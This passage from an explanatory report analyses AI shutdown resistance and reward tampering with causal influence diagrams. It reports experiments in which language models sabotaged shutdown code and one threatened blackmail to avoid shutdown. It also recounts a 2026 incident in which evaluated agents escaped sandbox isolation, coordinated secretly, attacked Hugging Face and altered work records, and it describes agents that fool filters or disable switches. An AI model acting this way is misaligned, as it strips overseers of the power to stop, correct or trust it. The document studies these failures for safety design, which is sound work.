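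The first tests used 100 runs per condition, according to Xataka On's *OpenAI Just Demonstrated That AI Systems No Longer Obey Unconditionally*. When not told to allow shutdown, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged it in 79 runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three. When told to allow shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in seven runs, OpenAI's Codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in one, while the Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied every time.

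Schlatter and colleagues later tested thirteen models for Palisade. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models in the user's message to allow shutdown lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% under an instruction with the same priority wording. The difference may come from where the instruction appeared. Palisade tested it in both the user's message and the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions.

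Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* that the models were confused about which instruction to follow. The report describes a similar experiment with 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro per condition. The model complied immediately in 7% of runs without advance instructions and in 84% when told beforehand to allow shutdown. When the instructions made clear that shutdown mattered more than the task, it complied in every run, even when told that a newer model would replace it. With the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 or more runs.

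The DeepMind team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save results before shutdown, so its initial failure rate of 93% does not measure sabotage and is not comparable with Palisade's figures. The perfect scores are also limited evidence, because a model that complies in 1,000 out of 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%. The team accepts that resistance might return in a modified environment.

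In another condition, the shutdown instruction arrived only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied in every run. The later timing removes the arrow from halting to task completion, so an agent that cares only about the task no longer has a control incentive on shutdown. The diagram predicts this result if the models resisted in order to finish their work. A model that valued its own survival would still have had a reason to resist. Gemini's written reasoning also fits the task-completion explanation, because whenever it failed to comply after an advance warning, it mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress.

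Some of the team's readers replied that this is exactly the behaviour they had worried about, since an agent can resist shutdown without an innate survival drive. One participant agreed that the models may have reasoned this way about the particular task, but saw little evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The distinction matters less for the causal diagram than for a theory of the models' motives, because in both cases a path leads from the agent's action through shutdown to something the agent pursues.

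Palisade also replied that ambiguity could not fully explain the resistance, because some models still resisted under stricter instructions. It favored the explanation that reinforcement learning had taught some models to prioritize finishing tasks over following instructions, but said this needed further study. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's stricter instructions in its own environment and found them less effective than its own wording. This supports the view that small changes in wording matter a great deal, and means that an operator cannot assume an apparently clear instruction will work.

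A participant in a one-week project for BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, repeated part of Palisade's experiment using o4-mini and 100 runs per condition. When the system prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the model bypassed shutdown in about 15% of runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, it never bypassed shutdown, though a true rate of up to about 3% would be consistent with that result.

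Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* tested a physical version, in which a language model controlled a robot dog and had to patrol a room containing a red shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes prevented the shutdown, for example by changing the shutdown code. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to show whether the physical rate was really lower. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour in simulation but did not eliminate it.

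The robot dog could interfere after the person pressed the button, between the button and the processes that were supposed to stop, so it did not have to keep the person away from the button. A designer who considered only what the dog's body could reach would have missed that path. The maths experiments also tested later steps in the shutdown process, because the decision to shut the model down had already been made.

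In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), which Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 tried to change its operator's decision to shut it down. It read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A perfectly reliable switch would not have protected against this, because the threat was meant to stop the supervisor from using it.

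These experiments show that language models can find and use several of the paths in the shutdown chain. The models tested were all from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer systems.

### How much a solution must cover

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he denies that the evidence shows they would do so when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. He notes that the maths task was a single task involving no significant harm, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. He also cites DeepMind's results as a sign that better explanations of shutdown requests may solve much of the problem.

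He therefore proposes a narrower target. When continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe, an agent should shut down on request and not try to prevent such requests. Otherwise, it should pursue its goals competently. He also replaces the button with a request that may arrive by any route.

Part of his argument concerns a theorem by Thornley. In Thornley's model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or press the button itself. If it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it will try to prevent a press. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the resulting prospects, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

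Thorstad replies that a request from a human gives the agent evidence that continuing may be harmful, as in the off-switch game, and that an agent may also care about respecting the request itself. He compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something unpleasant but drops it when asked. He argues that to defend Thornley's conclusion in catastrophic cases, one would have to show that the agent would misunderstand or disregard even an emphatic request.

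This reply depends on the operator making the request. If a robot has hidden a dangerous fault, the operator may see no reason to stop it, and the robot never receives the evidence that is supposed to change its decision. Thorstad's ban on preventing requests would cover this case if hiding the fault counts as prevention. A narrower reading of the ban would protect the later steps in the causal path but still let the robot manipulate the operator's information. Similarly, an agent could comply with a request to shut down and leave a dangerous process running, unless "shut down" includes stopping that process.

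Thorstad's main example of a solution that reduces performance too much is work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. In one small grid, the agent can press a button to extend a run from two steps to five and collect more coins. An ordinary agent usually does. The new training encourages the agent to choose each length equally often and to collect as many coins as it can in either.

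Thorstad points out that the loss can grow without limit as the longer run offers more coins, but the proportional loss is limited. If the shorter run yields $m$ coins and the longer one $n$, an agent that chooses each half the time collects $(m+n)/2$ on average, which is at least half of $n$. With more possible lengths, the proportional loss can be larger. Even half of an agent's output is a lot to lose if resistance to shutdown is rare and clearer instructions would prevent it.

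In return, the designers gain some protection against paths they have not found. An agent with no preference for longer runs has no reason to prolong a run by jamming a signal or deceiving an operator, even if the diagram omits those paths. It may still start a process that keeps running after the agent stops. Designers who instead give clear instructions and block the known paths may lose less performance, but they again depend on having found every path that matters.

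## Paths through the computer that runs the agent

Designers who draw a causal influence diagram usually begin by listing what the agent can do, then ask what each action affects. The warehouse robot can drive, lift boxes, speak to the operator and write entries in a delivery log. The designers assume that the robot influences the world only through these actions, and that each action has only the effects its description suggests. This is the declared-channels assumption. A side channel is a route of influence outside the declared actions and observations.

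The mathematics of reinforcement learning encourages this assumption, because an agent in a Markov decision process can change the state only by choosing from a fixed set of actions. But a real agent is also a program that uses memory, disk space, electricity and time on a computer. Its reward code runs on a computer as well, and its off-switch usually depends on a program too.

Suppose one server runs the warehouse robot's controller, the reward code and the program that handles the off-switch. The robot writes a long log entry for every box, and after some months the log fills the disk. The shutdown program then crashes because it has no room for its own records. The designers had listed writing to the log as one of the robot's actions, but their causal diagram had no arrow from it to the off-switch.

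| What the robot shares with its reward code and off-switch | How its actions can affect them |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Its route planner takes up so much of the processor that the shutdown program responds late |
| Files | It can write to the folder that holds the reward parameters |
| Network | Its map downloads delay the shutdown signal |
| Operator account | Its software has the operator's permission to change any setting |

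Some designs for preventing reward-function tampering assume that the reward function is private. Shared files can also break this assumption, because other programs may read the reward function from them.

### One node for the computer

Designers can represent all this sharing with one extra node. Let $C_2$ be the compute environment after the agent's first action: the hardware, operating system, files, network and other processes on which the agent and its reward process run. Suppose the original diagram already has nodes for the reward parameters $\Theta_2^R$, the sensor data $O_2$ and the shutdown signal $Z_2$, but the first action $A_1$ can affect reward only by changing the task state, as when the robot delivers a box. Adding an arrow from $A_1$ to $C_2$, and arrows from $C_2$ to the other parts of the system, completes four more paths:

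$$\begin{aligned}
&A_1 \to C_2 \to \Theta_2^R \to R_2\\
&A_1 \to C_2 \to O_2 \to R_2\\
&A_1 \to C_2 \to Z_2 \to S_3 \to R_3\\
&A_1 \to C_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3
\end{aligned}$$

The robot could use these paths by overwriting the reward parameters, replacing the camera image after it is taken, blocking the shutdown signal, or changing the program that will choose its next action. Before the change, Theorem 18 ruled out a control incentive on the reward parameters and on the shutdown signal, but it no longer rules out either. The sensor data already lay on a path to reward, because the camera records delivered boxes, but the robot can now change the data without delivering anything. In the shutdown-resistance experiments, models that altered the shutdown code used the path through $Z_2$.

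The arrow from $C_2$ to $A_2$ does not fit the usual notation, in which arrows into decision nodes carry only information. Everitt and colleagues otherwise treat decisions as coming from outside the diagram, but if the agent's program changes, a different program makes the next decision. Designers can represent this by redrawing $A_2$ as a chance node or by treating the altered program as a second agent.

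The extra node also shows that several safeguards can fail together. Suppose the warehouse has an activity log, an alarm and an off-switch, and the robot can defeat each in 2% of runs. If the failures are independent, all three fail in $0.02^3$ of runs, or eight in a million. Now suppose instead that one operator account controls all three, and the robot gains access to it in 2% of runs. All three then fail in 2% of runs, which is 2,500 times as often. A designer who checks the safeguards one at a time will find a 2% failure rate for each in both cases.

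A single node is too coarse, however, to distinguish harmless agents from dangerous ones. Almost every agent affects the computer it runs on, so the diagram will permit a control incentive on $C_2$ for both. To rule out that incentive, the designers have to split the node into parts that the agent can change and parts that it cannot. Atinafu and Cohen did this in effect when they scored their agents' work with a clean copy of the evaluation script outside the agents' folder. Ruling out the incentive then depends on a new missing arrow, from the agent's actions to where the clean copy is kept.

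### Circuits that used their surroundings

Engineers have seen the declared-channels assumption fail in systems much simpler than a robot. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how an attempt to design an oscillator produced a radio receiver instead. The experiment used an evolutionary algorithm, which scores many candidate designs and makes new ones by combining and varying the best. The algorithm connected ten transistors in different ways on a physical circuit board to try to produce a steady 25 kHz signal. Candidates also earned points for a strong output, even if it was only noise, because early designs would otherwise have had almost no chance of scoring.

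Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and the signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

The experimenters' model contained the circuit, its output and its score, but left out the radio waves in the laboratory. The circuit had no influence over the computers that emitted the waves, so a correct diagram would still show no control incentive on the emissions. But the circuit's design determined how much of the radio signal reached its output. The omitted path therefore ran from the design through the received signal to the score.

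In earlier experiments, Layzell's circuits had relied on the oscilloscope that measured them as an electrical connection to ground, and they stopped working when someone unplugged it. In the model, the oscilloscope had no effect on the circuit. When the experimenters added it to a simulation as a simple resistance, the simulated circuit worked, which confirmed that the model had left out the oscilloscope's effect.

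Other oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, although the laboratory had filtered its power supply. After the experimenters reloaded a circuit onto the board, it worked whether the iron was on or off, but only if they set the board's switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuit needed a starting condition, such as a leftover electrical charge, that only this order produced. The model had left out both the small disturbances in the power supply and the board's history.

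Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, had already used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a commercial chip. He scored each candidate by its performance on the real chip instead of in a simulation. The evolved circuit could distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without the clocks or timing components that an engineer would normally use. According to Bird and Layzell, its timing depended on a subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance. Engineers usually model such a chip as a network of logic gates that are either on or off, which leaves out the continuous voltages and delays that the circuit used.

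Thompson's circuit occupied a ten-by-ten array of cells. Some of these cells had no wired path to the output, yet holding them at a constant value changed how well the circuit performed. An engineer who drew a causal diagram from the wiring would have left out their effect.

People may know that a path is missing and still not know enough to add it to a causal diagram. Bird and Layzell simulated the evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the physical circuit, but the simulated circuits failed to oscillate. Replacing a transistor with a nominally identical one could change the output frequency by as much as 30%, so the circuits depended on differences between components that ordinary circuit diagrams don't show.

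Random variation, not planning by the circuits, produced designs that happened to use a path missing from the diagram, and the algorithm kept them because they scored well. A circuit's use of a path also doesn't establish a control incentive, because Definition 17 considers only optimal policies. If the best possible design was a genuine oscillator that ignored radio waves, there was no control incentive on the received signal, even though some high-scoring circuits depended on it.

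### Programs that can change the machine beneath them

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced their radio, because experimenters have to specify how each part of a simulated environment affects the circuit, and they include only the parts they consider relevant. This limits in advance what the circuit can use. An agent confined to a simulated world might still find a side channel, however, because the simulation is a program on a physical computer, and its code may permit things that its specification does not.

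In Super Mario, for example, players can use declared actions alone to trigger a bug that lets them run their own code. A model of the game's rules, with positions, enemies and points, leaves out the computer memory that holds the program and its data. Everitt and colleagues call the case "half-real" because the bug exists but the intelligent agent that uses it to raise its score is imaginary.

One hypothetical example is an automated system administrator, a reinforcement learning program that looks after a computer, installs security updates and earns reward for the machine's performance and integrity. The program notices that a value in memory matches its reward almost perfectly. It raises the value far above the normal range, then encrypts the system so that nothing can lower it again. Changing the value uses a path to reward through the computer's memory. Encrypting the system could also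 keep the owners from correcting or stopping the program, because their tools run on the same computer.

The designers of such an agent cannot remove the arrow from its actions to the compute environment, because its job is to manage the computer. They could move the reward code and the off-switch to another machine, but they would then have to check every connection between the two machines.

Another of the paper's hypothetical agents receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. The designers had declared the update channel but had drawn it only from the manufacturer to the agent.

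### Where the agent ends

To draw any of these diagrams, the designers must decide which parts of the computer belong to the agent. The earlier example of a policy optimiser that exploits errors in its own world model shows how much this choice matters.

Suppose the warehouse robot's world model predicts how many boxes the robot will deliver in an hour by each route, and a separate optimiser picks the route with the highest prediction. The model correctly predicts eight boxes by the main aisle, but wrongly predicts 20 by a shortcut because it has no record that the door there is locked. The optimiser picks the shortcut, and the robot delivers nothing.

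If the agent consists of the optimiser and the world model together, its utility is the number of boxes it really delivers. The prediction is part of its reasoning and has no node in the diagram, so the agent has simply made a mistake.

If the agent is the optimiser alone, its utility is the predicted number of boxes, and the world model is part of its environment. The diagram then contains the path

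$$\text{chosen route} \to \text{model's prediction} \to \text{predicted boxes}.$$

Theorem 18 permits a control incentive on the prediction, and with these numbers the incentive exists. The optimiser obtains 20 by choosing the short cut, but it would obtain 8 if the prediction were the one for the main aisle. The program and its behaviour are the same in both diagrams, but only one diagram contains an incentive to exploit the world model.

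Designers can use the narrow boundary to predict which errors the optimiser will seek out, and the wide one to ask whether the whole system has a reason to interfere with people or equipment. However, the wide boundary can hide a path. If the optimiser could write to the memory that stores the world model, it could raise the predictions directly, but the wide diagram would have no arrow for this because it would happen inside the agent.

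Everitt and colleagues classify an agent's incentive partly by whose actions lie on the paths from a variable to utility. If every path passes through the agent's own later actions, they conclude that the agent has an incentive only to get better information. If any path bypasses the agent's own actions, they treat the variable as a possible target for tampering, even if that path passes through another agent's actions.

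The verdict on the path from $C_2$ through $A_2$ to reward therefore depends on whether the same agent makes both decisions. If it does, it has a reason to keep its computer in good order so that its later decisions are well informed. If a different agent makes the second decision, the first may have an incentive to control that other agent. Developers often run many copies of one model on shared equipment, each with its own task, and the code does not determine whether these copies are one agent or many.

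### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. The agents were supposed to work separately, but their sandboxes could all reach the same internal service, which supplied software packages and could reach the internet.

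OpenAI had blocked direct connections between the agents and the internet, but the shared service provided an indirect path and also connected the agents to one another. A diagram showing only the sandboxes and the internet would have omitted the service that linked them. OpenAI now acknowledges that shared services can provide "transitive paths outside the intended environment".

Agents in training runs had already been leaving notes for one another on the service since May. In early July, their activity overloaded it. OpenAI took it offline, closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt it, which also erased the notes. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages. OpenAI had removed particular routes through the service, but the agents still shared the service itself.

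Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the evaluation organisation METR, with Greenblatt joining from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

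Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. To pass, an agent had to submit a piece of data called a flag as proof of success. Within hours, agents worked out how to produce valid flags without solving their tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any improperly obtained flag.

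Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. Wanting to learn about the scorer better explains why agents that already had a flag continued the attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the technical report, accepts that in many cases beliefs about the scorer kept the attack going.

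The finding about motive is still somewhat uncertain. The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and had to rely on AI agents, which sometimes made mistakes, for much of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigation also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

The incident involved several paths that a single compute node would have revealed. Agents reached one another, the internet and some records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts, although every alteration they saw was a small test. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, so the two accounts may concern different logs. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to a cluster that supported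 OpenAI's virtual machines. An administrator can usually start and stop the machines on such a cluster, so this access could have opened a path to the shutdown mechanism. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that two OpenAI agents weakened parts of the company's internal monitoring during coding tasks in October 2026.

The agents tried to alter the record of their work because they feared the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. A correct diagram of the evaluation therefore has no arrow from the record of an agent's work to its score, and there is no control incentive on the record.

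When an agent's beliefs differ systematically from reality, Everitt and colleagues draw one diagram of reality and another of the agent's beliefs, and they use the second to predict its behaviour. For ExploitGym, designers with only a perfect diagram of their own scorer would have wrongly predicted that the agents had no reason to touch the records. To predict correctly, they would also have needed to know what the agents had read about the test, because the agents' mistaken belief came from the published ExploitGym paper.

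Some agents even volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents cheat. This is a loss if each agent's utility is its own score, but it can be a gain if the whole group counts as one agent. For example, if an agent gives up a 10% chance of passing and thereby raises the chances of 50 others by one percentage point each, the group loses 0.1 expected passes and gains 0.5.

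But we can't establish that the agents were maximising the group's score by redrawing the boundary after the event until their behaviour looks optimal. Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help peers, and OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were meant to collaborate. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% took part in it. A few others read the same messages, judged the attack unethical and refused, although the same paths were open to them.

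## When an agent follows a path its designers left out

The ExploitGym agents that altered the records of their work acted on a causal path that existed only in their beliefs. In most cases of concern, the path is real but missing from a diagram, and the result depends on which diagram omits it. One diagram shows the world as it is, another is the designers' drawing, and a third shows the causal structure that the agent's planner or learning algorithm assumes when it selects actions. Everitt and colleagues call this assumed structure the agent's belief, though it may be only an assumption built into a line of code.

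### Who has the path in their diagram

In an earlier example, a cable carries the stop signal from the warehouse switch to a transmitter, and the robot can break the cable by driving over it. So there is a causal path from the robot's actions, through the cable, to the number of boxes delivered, whether or not the designers or the robot know about it.

| In the designers' drawing? | In the agent's model? | Result |
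|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The designers can see the incentive and act on it |
| No | Yes | The agent has an incentive that the designers cannot see |
| Yes | No | The path does not affect the agent's plans, and the designers can guard it |
| No | No | The path does not affect the agent's plans, but trial and error may still find it |

Suppose the robot plans its routes with a contractor's map that shows the cable and its purpose. The robot can work out that breaking the cable would prevent shutdown. The designers, relying on their own drawing, expect the robot to leave its shutdown mechanism alone.

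If the robot's model doesn't include the cable, its planner predicts the same number of boxes whether the cable is intact or broken. The robot will never detour to break the cable, but it may still drive over it if the shortest route crosses it.

A robot that doesn't plan at all can still learn to break the cable. Suppose it tries different routes and repeats those that earned the most. On days when it crosses the cable early, nobody can stop it at noon, so it delivers ten boxes instead of its usual average of 7.5. The learning algorithm makes that route more likely, although nothing in the robot represents a cable or a shutdown. The robot learns from real trials instead of a model, so it can use any path in the world that its actions happen to reach. Everitt and colleagues accordingly leave open whether an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to exploit a path.

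*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) mentions a real case in which an agent got around a safeguard. Saunders and colleagues had trained a filter to block the agent's dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter.

### Leaving a path out of the agent's model on purpose

Designers can also deliberately keep a path out of the agent's model. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards*, describe "effective disbelief", where an agent behaves as if a particular event could never happen. They also describe agents that switch from one reward function to another as if they had not expected the change.

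The agents that ignore future reward changes, described in the section on reward code, work in a similar way. Everitt and colleagues call them TI-ignoring. TI stands for time inconsistency, which arises when an agent's later actions serve a different reward function from its present one. At each step, a TI-ignoring agent considers every policy it could follow until the end of the episode. It predicts the states each policy would lead to and totals their scores under its present reward function. It then takes the first action of the policy with the highest total. At the next step, it repeats the calculation with whatever reward function it has by then.

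An agent that accounts for time inconsistency works backwards instead. It starts with the last decision and calculates what it would do under every reward function it might have at that point. It uses the answers to evaluate the decision before that, and repeats this until it reaches the present.

In the earlier example with a faulty reward for rocks, blocking the user's correction reduced the agent's reward by 6 and protected 40. A TI-ignoring agent assumes that it will go on collecting rocks whatever the user does, so it predicts that the rocks will stay in the goal area even if the correction arrives. It counts the loss of 6 but not the 40 protected, so it doesn't block the correction.

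Everitt and colleagues need two diagrams to represent this agent. The diagram of the world includes the path by which the first action can preserve the reward function, but the diagram of the agent's model omits it.

The agent's model is false, however, and an agent that learns from experience may come to learn the true one. Suppose the agent estimates the value of delivering rocks from what happened after past deliveries. After some of them, the user corrected the reward function and the agent then removed the rocks. The estimate is therefore lower where a correction is likely, which gives the agent a reason to prevent corrections. The 2019 edition of the reward-tampering paper warns that an agent might accidentally learn the true model this way. It suggests the risk is greater with on-policy algorithms, which learn the value of the policy they are following, than with off-policy algorithms,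 which can learn about a different policy.

Programmers can also make the opposite mistake. An agent meant to learn a user's true preferences should take into account what it will learn later. The 2021 edition points out that such an agent will be TI-ignoring if a programmer has it score every predicted future with its current best guess of those preferences. Designers therefore have to examine the algorithm as well as the environment to know which causal diagram an agent uses.

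### Four learning algorithms in the same environment

Langlois and Everitt studied how this choice of algorithm affects an agent's response to interruption. They extended the Markov decision process with a rule $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Normally this equals $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the agent chooses $a$, but an overseer, a safety constraint or a damaged motor may change the action. The rule can depend on the whole policy, so it can also represent an overseer who inspects a neural network before letting it act.

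An agent can avoid such changes by steering towards states where they are less likely, for example by disabling its off-switch or hiding from the overseer. Langlois and Everitt call the incentive to do this an adversarial state incentive. An agent can also adopt a policy that doesn't trigger such changes, such as one that looks harmless under inspection. Langlois and Everitt call this incentive an adversarial policy incentive.

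Three of the four algorithms they tested estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate towards

$$R + \gamma V',$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V'$ is the estimated value of the next state. The three algorithms differ in how they calculate $V'$.

| Algorithm | How it values the next state | State incentive | Policy incentive |
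|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best action available there | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | By an action drawn from the agent's own policy | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the action that actually takes place there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | It compares whole policies by total reward instead | Yes | Yes |

Suppose an overseer always stops the robot in one aisle. Q-learning values that aisle by the best thing the robot could do there, even though the overseer never lets it happen. Empirical Sarsa counts the forced stop, so its estimate of the aisle's value falls, and the robot may gain from avoiding the aisle or disabling the switch. But Empirical Sarsa still chooses each current action as if nobody would change it. An evolution strategy tries whole policies and favours those that earn more reward, so any path from the policy to reward can influence the result.

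Langlois and Everitt built a small environment with an imperfect supervisor. The agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, but gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same outcomes earn 2 and 3, respectively. Aborting earns −3. When the agent enters reality, the supervisor simulates its policy, and if the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real agent abort.

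All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the policies below. The average rewards follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Where it chooses to act | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
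| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and always completed the task would earn 1.8 on average, but none of the algorithms learned to do this. The evolution strategy produced an agent that behaved well in simulation but exploited the flaw when in reality, although it had no explicit model of the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a treacherous turn, in which an AI system cooperates until it can safely stop. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite earning the least, because they exploit the flaw openly, so the overseer can see that the reward function is wrong.

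They also tested the algorithms on the off-switch gridworld. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not. The Virtual Sarsa result is less certain because individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies, probably due to the fixed learning rate.

An algorithm that ignores an overseer's changes to its actions also ignores changes caused by damage to itself. In another gridworld, a bottle of whisky on the agent's route gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two algorithms avoided it. Designers can sometimes avoid this trade-off by recording the action the agent intended instead of the one that took place. The whisky's effect then counts as part of the environment, so Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. This works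 only if the change depends solely on what the policy would do in the current state.

The experiments also contradict the earlier suggestion about on-policy and off-policy algorithms. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, yet in theory it ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does. Whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on which next action it uses in its update.

All four algorithms faced the same switch and supervisor. If designers diagrammed only the environment, they would find both adversarial incentives. That finding would be correct for the evolution strategy but a false alarm for Q-learning, whose update is based on the assumption that nobody will change its actions. Langlois and Everitt conclude that designers can use such assumptions to "intentionally blind" an agent to parts of its environment.

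The guarantee for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Designers usually encourage this by making the agent act randomly some of the time, but an overseer may override the random actions too. The proof also covers only agents that store a separate value for each state and action, so it does not extend directly to large neural networks.

### Influence without a control incentive

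An agent that does not account for a path can still have effects along it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to control incentives in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a study of AI systems that can change what people want. They argue that earlier definitions depend on the causal structure of the training setup and treat any other influence as an accidental side effect. Relying on such definitions means assuming that side effects are usually less harmful than deliberate influence. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, partly because earlier work with a simulated recommender system suggested that the assumption fails in many real settings.

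In the main example, a system earns reward only for making its choices as random as possible. No path leads from people's preferences to this reward, so the system has no control incentive on those preferences. But a news feed that chose its articles at random could still change its readers' interests. If every policy that maximises the reward has this effect, successful training will reliably produce it.

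Carroll and colleagues therefore compare what happens under the trained system with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Let $\theta_t$ be a person's cognitive state at time $t$, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, and let $\xi^\theta$ be the sequence of these states. Let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be the policy of always doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ changes the probabilities of these sequences:

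$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

This definition also covers influence by agents that evaluate the future with a person's original preferences, as TI-ignoring agents do. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant encourages him to become one, and he then dislikes the life. The assistant should still keep encouraging him according to his original preferences. It places no value on changing his preferences, but pursuing his original ambition changes them.

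To apply the broader definition, designers must decide what counts as doing nothing. For a recommender system, this could mean showing an empty page or listing posts by date, and the choice affects which changes count as influence. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but consider the comparison useful for theoretical analysis.

The definition also doesn't distinguish harmful influence from the good influence of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. When Carroll and colleagues required a system to leave the natural development of a person's preferences unchanged, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of their examples. They also considered allowing influence if the person would prefer the result to inaction under every set of preferences the person might develop, but this can still leave inaction as the only acceptable policy.

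The broader definition also makes it harder to rule out influence using the diagram alone. Designers can remove a control incentive by cutting the path between a variable and utility, but the variable may still change as a side effect. To rule out influence, they must show that no directed path leads from the agent's actions to the person. Few useful systems meet this condition, and checking it depends entirely on the arrows leading out of the agent's actions, which designers can easily miss.

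The narrower concept is still useful for choosing safeguards. A robot that might back into its off-switch by accident needs only a guard rail around the switch. If it has a control incentive on the switch, it may look for a way around the rail.

### Whether an unused path is harmless

Designers who discover an omitted path might leave it open because no agent has used it. This choice is most defensible when the learning algorithm ignores the path. If the conditions of Langlois and Everitt's theorem hold, a Q-learning agent will not learn to disable its switch to avoid interruptions, even with more training. Their results are also evidence against the common assumption that reinforcement learning always produces an agent that maximises reward.

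Other agents may not use the path simply because their skill or experience is limited. A planner may start using a path once its model includes that path, even if nothing in the building has changed. In the camera-blocking experiment with MONA, for example, agents learned to block the camera only if they planned far enough ahead.

Greater capability doesn't necessarily make an agent more likely to use such a path. On the original tasks in Thaman's benchmark, the older DeepSeek-R1-Zero used shortcuts and Claude Opus 4.5 used none. Opus 4.5 began to use a few when the honest solutions became longer, though the available shortcuts were the same. Its behavior on the original tasks therefore did not predict what it would do on harder ones.

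Exploration matters because an agent may need several unlikely actions in a row to discover a path. Suppose a robot chooses one of five moves at random on 10% of its steps, and its usual policy would never choose the moves that break the cable. Each of those moves then has a 2% chance of occurring when needed. If breaking the cable takes one move, the robot will do so about once in 50 attempts. If it takes four in a row, the chance is

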